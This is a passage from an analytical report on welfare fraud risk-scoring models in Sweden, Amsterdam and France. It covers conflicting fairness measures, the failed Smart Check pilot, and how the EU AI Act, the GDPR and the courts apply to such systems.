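The agency's broader justification was the scale of cheating. It estimates that it wrongly pays out SEK 1.3 billion a year in the benefit for parents of sick children, including SEK 800 million to people who defraud it.

Lighthouse Reports found that the agency had calculated the second figure without investigating anyone's intentions. Caseworkers had checked a random sample of applications and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2 percent of them. The agency then counted every application with two or more wrongly paid days as intentional fraud, which covered nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes. With a cutoff of four days, the share drops to just over 6 percent. The agency refused to explain why it had chosen two, saying that the answer would help fraudsters.

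The reporters also cite the outcomes of criminal cases. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds involving this benefit and referred 1,686 to the police. In 2023 prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. These figures are weaker evidence against the agency's fraud estimate than the arbitrary cutoff is, because intent is hard to prove in court and a dropped case does not establish an honest mistake. But an agency that cannot distinguish fraud from honest mistakes should not publish a precise figure for fraud.

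### Why the fairness measures conflict

Amsterdam's officials had tried to deal with these objections before anyone raised them. Their first version of Smart Check shows why that was difficult. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who is worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
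| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group) | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

Among applicants whose applications had nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were much more likely than Dutch ones to be investigated. But the model's flags were more often mistaken for Dutch applicants. People could therefore cite the false positive rate to argue that the model was biased against migrants, or the false discovery rate to argue that it wasn't.

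Based on the numbers, about 47 of every 100 Dutch applicants in the data merited investigation, compared with 60 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants. The model flagged about 35 of the 100 Dutch applicants, of whom 21 merited investigation and 14 did not. Those 14 are 40 percent of the Dutch applicants flagged, but only 26 percent of the 53 who did not merit investigation, which is the false positive rate. The model flagged 53 of the 100 non-Dutch applicants, of whom 35 merited investigation and 18 did not. Although those 18 are only a third of the non-Dutch applicants flagged, the false positive rate is about 44 percent because just 40 non-Dutch applicants did not merit investigation.

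The relationship between the measures holds for any model:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × TPR

Here FPR is the false positive rate, FDR is the false discovery rate, p is the share of the group that merits investigation, and TPR is the share of those people whom the model flags. If Amsterdam had given both groups the same FDR and TPR, the first factor would still have made the FPR about 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. Unless its model never flagged anyone wrongly, the city could have removed that gap only by accepting a difference in FDR or TPR.

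The difference between 47 and 60 is open to question because it reflects the judgement of city staff, and Amsterdam admitted that its labels were subjective. If staff were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, their bias would explain part of the difference.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it considered investigation without cause the main harm and thought groups should bear it equally. It rejected the false discovery rate as too concerned with efficiency. Both choices are defensible but political, and city council members learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

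### The Smart Check pilot

By then the city had worked on Smart Check for about four years. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real errors among them, and avoid the biases of its caseworkers. The model did not use gender, nationality or age. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients, opposed it. The council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It also called the algorithm disproportionate, given that only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

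In the first tests, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data. Among past cases that had merited investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. They did the opposite for cases that had not merited it. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion, which the model could learn from other inputs even though nationality was not one of them. The gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared, but the gap in the false discovery rate grew, as expected from the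 formula. The gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not tried to correct, also grew.

The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications between June and August 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that merited investigation. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

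Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks the idea was wrong from the start. He argues that correcting for one trait leaves bias against combinations of traits, and that it is illegitimate to judge people by the past behaviour of others. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model.

The pilot alone cannot settle that dispute, because this model had problems that others might avoid. More than half of its training cases merited investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was therefore too low, which would explain the excess flags and would have been easy to fix. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance, since 1,600 applications produce few wrongful flags in each group. The pilot shows that passing a bias test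 on old data is poor evidence of how a model will treat new applicants. It provides little evidence on whether a model trained on a large random sample would do better, and de Zwart's moral objection would apply to that model too.

After cancelling Smart Check, Amsterdam went back to the caseworkers whose bias it had measured, so the cancellation did not make the process fair. "It's a bit like no decision," says Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, in the Pulitzer Center story. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council is not surprised that caseworkers discriminate, and says the council had always said so. Her group wanted the city to focus on the cost of living and on the burden recipients face in documenting every change in their lives.

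### CNAF's defence of targeting

When CNAF first responded in 2023, it left a detailed list of questions unanswered and sent a general statement instead. CNAF said the model was meant to sort files by complexity and used its variables "without discriminatory intent". According to Lighthouse Reports, Nicolas Grivel, the agency's director, then confirmed to Le Monde that CNAF had never audited any of its models for bias. Without such audits, the agency could sincerely intend no discrimination and still not know whether its models discriminated.

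CNAF also pointed out that some checks show it owes the claimant money. This was true of 17 percent of the checks the model prompted, but CNAF had trained the model to detect only overpayments. The agency later explained that claimants and local offices correct 90 percent of underpayments within two years without a check, but only 40 percent of overpayments. That is a sensible reason to focus on overpayments, though it means the checks benefit claimants only as a side effect.

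Grivel was more combative in public, telling the French Senate in January 2024, "We do not target single parent families, not at all," according to The Connexion's *Benefit controls in France*. He said families in fragile positions were checked more only because there were more of them among claimants. That explanation is inconsistent with CNAF's own figures. Single-parent families are about 16 percent of recipient households and account for 27 percent of the large, long-running overpayments, but they made up 49 percent of the households with the top 1 percent of scores in the model then in use. Grivel may have meant that nobody set out to target them. CNAF would need to publish how often its flags on single parents were correct before anyone could judge whether their higher rate of overpayment justifies their share of the top scores.

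CNAF's 2026 defence is much more serious. The agency trained its new model on 12,000 randomly selected files, which avoids the problem that spoiled Rotterdam's training data. It does not update the model with the results of later checks, so the model cannot keep reinforcing its own choices. The agency kept variables reflecting households' economic situation, arguing that this is unavoidable when many benefits depend on income. It also points out that households with no income would be checked more often under random selection than under the model, because they have little to declare and so make fewer mistakes than households with low, changeable earnings.

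One of CNAF's other arguments is misleading. Its *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) repeats that fewer than 1 percent of all checks use the model, but most of all checks are automatic comparisons of data that a claimant may never notice. In 2024 the model prompted 46 percent of in-person checks, the kind that can bring an inspector to someone's home.

Grivel's testimony under oath in January 2026 points towards a different remedy, which is to prevent errors in claimants' declarations. In the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d’enquête visant à lever les incertitudes budgétaires* (2026), he estimated that 60 percent of quarterly income declarations had contained at least one error, and blamed the complexity of the benefits. Since March 2025 CNAF has pre-filled the declarations for the main income support and in-work benefits, and claimants accept 96 percent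 of them unchanged. Not all of those will be correct, but the reform should prevent many mistakes that CNAF would otherwise need a risk score to find.

CNAF still maintains that it needs targeting because it has too few inspectors. When members of its ethics committee pressed it on the alternatives, the agency replied that without the model, inspectors might choose files by their own, possibly biased, criteria (*Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données*, 2025). It now plans to compare the model's results with those of two simpler methods, random selection and checking the households that receive the most money. If checking those households works nearly as well as the model, the agency will struggle to argue that it needs to score 13.8 million households every month.

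## What European law requires and what regulators and courts have done

Swedish and French officials defended their models by saying that a score only leads to a check and that a human makes the decision. The European Commission reads the EU's AI Act as holding welfare agencies to the duties for high-risk systems despite that defence, though it might still succeed under data protection law.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and lists others as high-risk in Annex III. An agency may use a high-risk system, but both the agency and the system's developer must meet a set of duties.

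### Selecting people for investigation

Point 5(a) of Annex III covers AI systems that public authorities intend to use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" those benefits. It doesn't mention selecting people for checks. An agency could therefore argue that its model only estimates the risk of an error and that the investigator evaluates eligibility.

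The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reject that argument. In one of their examples, which closely resembles the Swedish system, software analyses benefit applications for irregularities or signs of fraud and passes those it flags to a human case handler. The Commission classes this as high-risk because the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay, suspension or a possible refusal.

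That example involves new applications, while Rotterdam and CNAF scored people already receiving benefits. The difference probably doesn't matter, because the Commission also counts a later check as an evaluation of eligibility, including one that ends in a demand for repayment. It excludes tax remission, which it does not consider a benefit as such. The Dutch childcare allowance would probably still count, because it was a payment and not a tax reduction.

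Article 6(3) lets a developer exempt a listed system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The Commission reads these exemptions narrowly. A system that translates an application or finds the relevant legal provisions would qualify, but one that evaluates the individual case would not. This makes it harder to exempt a system that chooses whom to investigate, even though that sounds like preparation.

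The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so an agency would lose this argument even on a generous reading. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A welfare risk score does this. Adding a human reviewer or splitting the software into modules that look harmless on their own doesn't change the classification.

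The profiling rule is the stronger of the two grounds because it is in the Act itself. The guidelines are a consultation draft from May 2026, and only the courts can give a binding interpretation. Developers also make the initial decision about whether their own system is exempt, so an agency's mistake may go unnoticed for some time.

### The ban on social scoring

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(c) has banned some uses of AI to score people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies when the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate to the behaviour, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from.

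The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices include a welfare example. An agency would break the ban if it estimated the probability of fraud from characteristics with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality, access to the internet or behaviour on social platforms. It may use lawfully collected data that is relevant to the benefit. The Commission also accepts that singling people out for extra inspections can be unfavourable treatment, so the ban can apply even when nobody loses money.

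Some of Rotterdam's 315 inputs seem at risk of failing this test, including whether recipients played sports and what caseworkers thought of their appearance. No authority will apply the ban to Rotterdam's model, because the city stopped using it more than three years before the ban took effect. A model built on income and household composition is much less likely to fail. For models between these two, "no apparent connection" is a vague standard, since any input that a trained model uses has some statistical connection with past errors. The Commission's 2026 draft does not resolve this. It classes a system that predicts fraud from demographic, behavioural and financial data as high-risk, on the assumption that the system is not already banned.

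### Whether a simple scorecard is AI

These rules apply only if the software is an AI system, the first condition in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The Act defines AI by its ability to infer from input how to generate outputs such as predictions. It does not cover software that only executes rules written by people. A scorecard is probably not AI if officials decide that an irregular income is worth ten points and a recent move five, and a computer adds up the points.

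Rotterdam's 500 decision trees clearly count as AI under the Act, because the training procedure learned them from past cases. CNAF's models were also learned from past cases, but they are harder to classify because they consist only of fixed weights. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI name logistic regression, CNAF's technique, in a passage on established methods that do not go beyond "basic data processing" and so fall outside the Act. The passage is about systems that speed up or approximate mathematical optimisation, and it is far from clear that it covers a model that predicts people's behaviour. The better reading is that it doesn't, because CNAF's weights were learned from data rather than written by staff. But an agency that wanted to avoid the Act could cite the passage.

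Legal protection should not depend on whether a system counts as AI. A family under investigation is no better off if its score came from a simple formula, and a hand-written scorecard can be as biased as the officials who wrote it. Data protection law avoids this problem because its definition of profiling covers any automated processing, whether or not the software is AI.

### What the duties would have revealed

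The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. An agency that builds its own model is both, as Rotterdam was after it took over from Accenture.

**Data governance (Article 10).** Providers must use training data that is relevant and sufficiently representative, and must examine it for biases that could lead to discrimination. Rotterdam would have had to address having only 52 people under 27 in its training data, and to run a bias check, such as the unused script in its code. But the Act sets no numerical limit on bias and does not specify which measure of fairness to use. Sweden's lenient test could arguably count as an examination, and Amsterdam would have faced the same conflict between error rates. The results go into technical documentation that is available to the authorities but not to the public.

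Agencies have sometimes been unsure whether they may use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to test for bias. The Act originally allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, extends the permission to deployers, such as an agency that buys its model from a company, but only where the data is strictly necessary and subject to strict safeguards.

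Article 27 requires a public body to write an impact assessment before it first uses a high-risk system. The assessment must describe whom the system is likely to affect, what harm it could do to them, how humans will oversee it and how people can complain. This would have forced the Swedish agency to address the harm of delayed payments, which it denied put people at a disadvantage. But public bodies write these assessments themselves. Amsterdam did its own with unusual care, and its model still failed in the pilot.

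Article 49 of the AI Act requires providers and public-sector deployers to register high-risk systems in an EU database, which is open to the public for welfare systems. Each entry includes the system's purpose, a brief description of its inputs and logic, and a summary of the impact assessment. Reporters would no longer need to file requests to learn that a model exists, but they would still need to request the weights, the model file and the outcome data, which led to the most important findings.

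Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a deployer to tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Under this rule, Rotterdam's residents would have learned that the city was scoring them, but not what their scores were.

Under Article 86, people can demand a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main reasons for it. This right applies only if the agency based the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An agency might argue that a flag is not such a decision, and that it based its later decision about the benefit on the investigator's findings. The Commission's reading of Annex III does not settle this question, because Article 86 has its own wording.

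The Act does not regulate selection by humans, so notice and explanation would not have helped Oran much, whom Rotterdam's officials selected without the model. For the same reason, the Act doesn't cover Amsterdam's caseworkers.

### The delay

The high-risk duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU published the amending regulation on 24 July. The main reasons it gave for relief were that technical standards and the national bodies meant to supervise compliance were late. The duties for systems listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The social scoring ban remains in force.

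High-risk systems already in service when the rules begin have longer to comply. Under Article 111 as adopted in 2024, they are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but public authorities must bring even unchanged systems into compliance by 2 August 2030. The amending regulation kept a grace period and clarified which systems qualify for it, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

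An agency with a model already in use could therefore avoid the new duties until more than seven years after the first Rotterdam stories. The rule also gives agencies a perverse incentive to leave flawed models alone, because redesigning one ends its grace period. CNAF may not benefit for the whole period, because it has replaced its models roughly every four to six years.

### The Swedish inquiry

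Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, used existing law to open an inquiry into the Social Insurance Agency on 19 June 2025, almost seven months after Lighthouse published its findings. The opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), cites the Lighthouse article as one reason for the inquiry and includes a copy as an appendix.

IMY asked how the agency selected parents of sick children for checks, whether it used AI or another algorithm, and when it had begun. It also asked what personal data the agency processed, how many people this affected, and whether they included anyone other than the applicants. It requested the agency's data protection impact assessment, if there was one. IMY planned to follow these preliminary questions with more specific ones about legality, and warned that it could issue a reprimand, order changes or impose a fine.

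The inquiry never got that far. The agency replied on 5 September, two weeks after the deadline, that it had used a machine-learning risk profile but had withdrawn it a little over a month earlier. That puts the withdrawal in late July or early August, after the inquiry had begun. The agency said it was checking whether the system complied with the AI Act. IMY closed the case on 18 November. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), a decision of barely a page, explains that it did so because the processing had stopped and the agency had no current plans to resume it.

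The reporting clearly contributed to the inquiry, since IMY cited it. The timing suggests that the inquiry caused the withdrawal, but the agency's own explanation is also plausible, because it then expected the high-risk duties to apply within a year. Both may have played a part. No authority had ordered the agency to give up the model, which it had defended for years.

IMY's decision to stop there is disappointing, because data protection law allows an authority to reprimand an organisation for processing that has already ended. It is also understandable, since regulators have limited staff and it makes sense to concentrate on systems that are still running. Because IMY stopped, nobody has established whether the agency's scoring was lawful, and the parents it flagged have no official finding to rely on. Other agencies may also conclude that they can end an inquiry by switching off the model.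 The agency could still bring its model back, since it said only that it had no plans to do so "for the time being".

In 2026, Sweden's National Audit Office criticised weak prevention of discrimination. Such an audit can prompt an agency to change its practices, but it does not decide whether anyone broke the law.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Agencies have usually seen no conflict with Article 22, because a human makes the final decision.

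The EU Court of Justice made that position harder to defend in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise neither company would be accountable for the automated part, since SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

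How SCHUFA applies to welfare depends on the decision in question. It is of little help to claimants challenging the loss of a benefit, because the score does not determine that decision. Most of the checks that CNAF's model prompted did not lead to a repayment, so inspectors were evidently not just confirming the score. SCHUFA seems more relevant to the decision to investigate someone. CNAF's inspectors check almost everyone in the top 1 percent of scores, which looks very much like drawing strongly on the score.

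Claimants would then have to show that an investigation affects them as significantly as a refused loan. That argument is strong when an agency withholds money during the investigation, as Sweden's does, or sends an inspector to someone's home. It is weaker when the agency asks for one document. The court has not decided the question for welfare.

At a meeting in November 2025, CNAF's ethics working group noted that a decisive score might count as an automated decision under SCHUFA even when a human is involved. According to the minutes, there is a high risk of litigation over targeting models across Europe, and the central issue is whether inspectors are really free to depart from the score. The minutes also record that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has urged governments since 2017 to abandon such models, and that CNAF would find it hard to avoid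 a debate about random checks.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

French campaigners are putting these arguments to the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, in case no. 498440. Fifteen organisations led by La Quadrature du Net brought the case in October 2024. La Quadrature du Net's *Requête introductive d'instance*, the original application, challenges CNAF's refusal to abolish the scoring. CNAF did not answer their request to abolish it, which French law treats as a refusal. Ten more organisations joined in January 2026, including the trade union confederation CGT and AlgorithmWatch, where Braun used to work.

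The claims come in order of preference, so the court needs to consider the later ones only if the earlier ones fail:

1. The scoring breaks Article 22 of the GDPR.
2. It is disproportionate. According to La Quadrature du Net, CNAF processes the data of more than 32 million people every month to calculate the scores.
3. It discriminates indirectly, meaning that apparently neutral criteria put protected groups at a disadvantage without adequate justification.
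4. It discriminates directly, by treating people worse because of a protected characteristic.

In its 2026 brief, the coalition also argues that even if CNAF's refusal was lawful at the time, it has since become unlawful. This matters because CNAF replaced its model while the case was pending and could say that the dispute is now about a system that no longer exists. The coalition's best evidence against that reply is CNAF's internal study from 2025, which covers both the old and the new model. La Quadrature du Net, which added the study to the case in December, says CNAF acknowledges discriminatory effects in it.

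The Défenseur des droits also sent the court an opinion in October 2025. It concluded that CNAF had not provided enough information to show that checking some protected groups more often was a necessary and appropriate way to achieve its legitimate aims. La Quadrature du Net goes further than this when it says the opinion "confirmed" serious discrimination. CNAF's failure to show this can be enough for the claimants to win, because once they have established a disadvantage, the agency has to justify it. CNAF could still win by producing better evidence.

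CNAF responds to the claim of direct discrimination by saying that its model does not use gender or nationality. This answers only part of the claim, because French law also prohibits discrimination based on age, disability, family situation and economic vulnerability, and CNAF's models have used information on several of these. CNAF also argues that many benefits depend on income. This is a good defence of using income as an input, but it is less convincing for disability benefits, which La Quadrature du Net lists among the factors that raise a household's score.

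The coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice, whose interpretation would apply throughout the EU. La Quadrature du Net bases its request on the range of French and European organisations involved, which is a weak legal reason. A stronger one is that it is unsettled whether SCHUFA covers selection for a welfare investigation. A court of last resort generally has to refer an unresolved question of EU law if it needs the answer to decide the case, but the Conseil d'État could avoid a referral by finding the law clear or ruling on other grounds.

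The government and CNAF have asked the court to dismiss the case. La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing in spring 2026, but no ruling appeared to have been published by early December.
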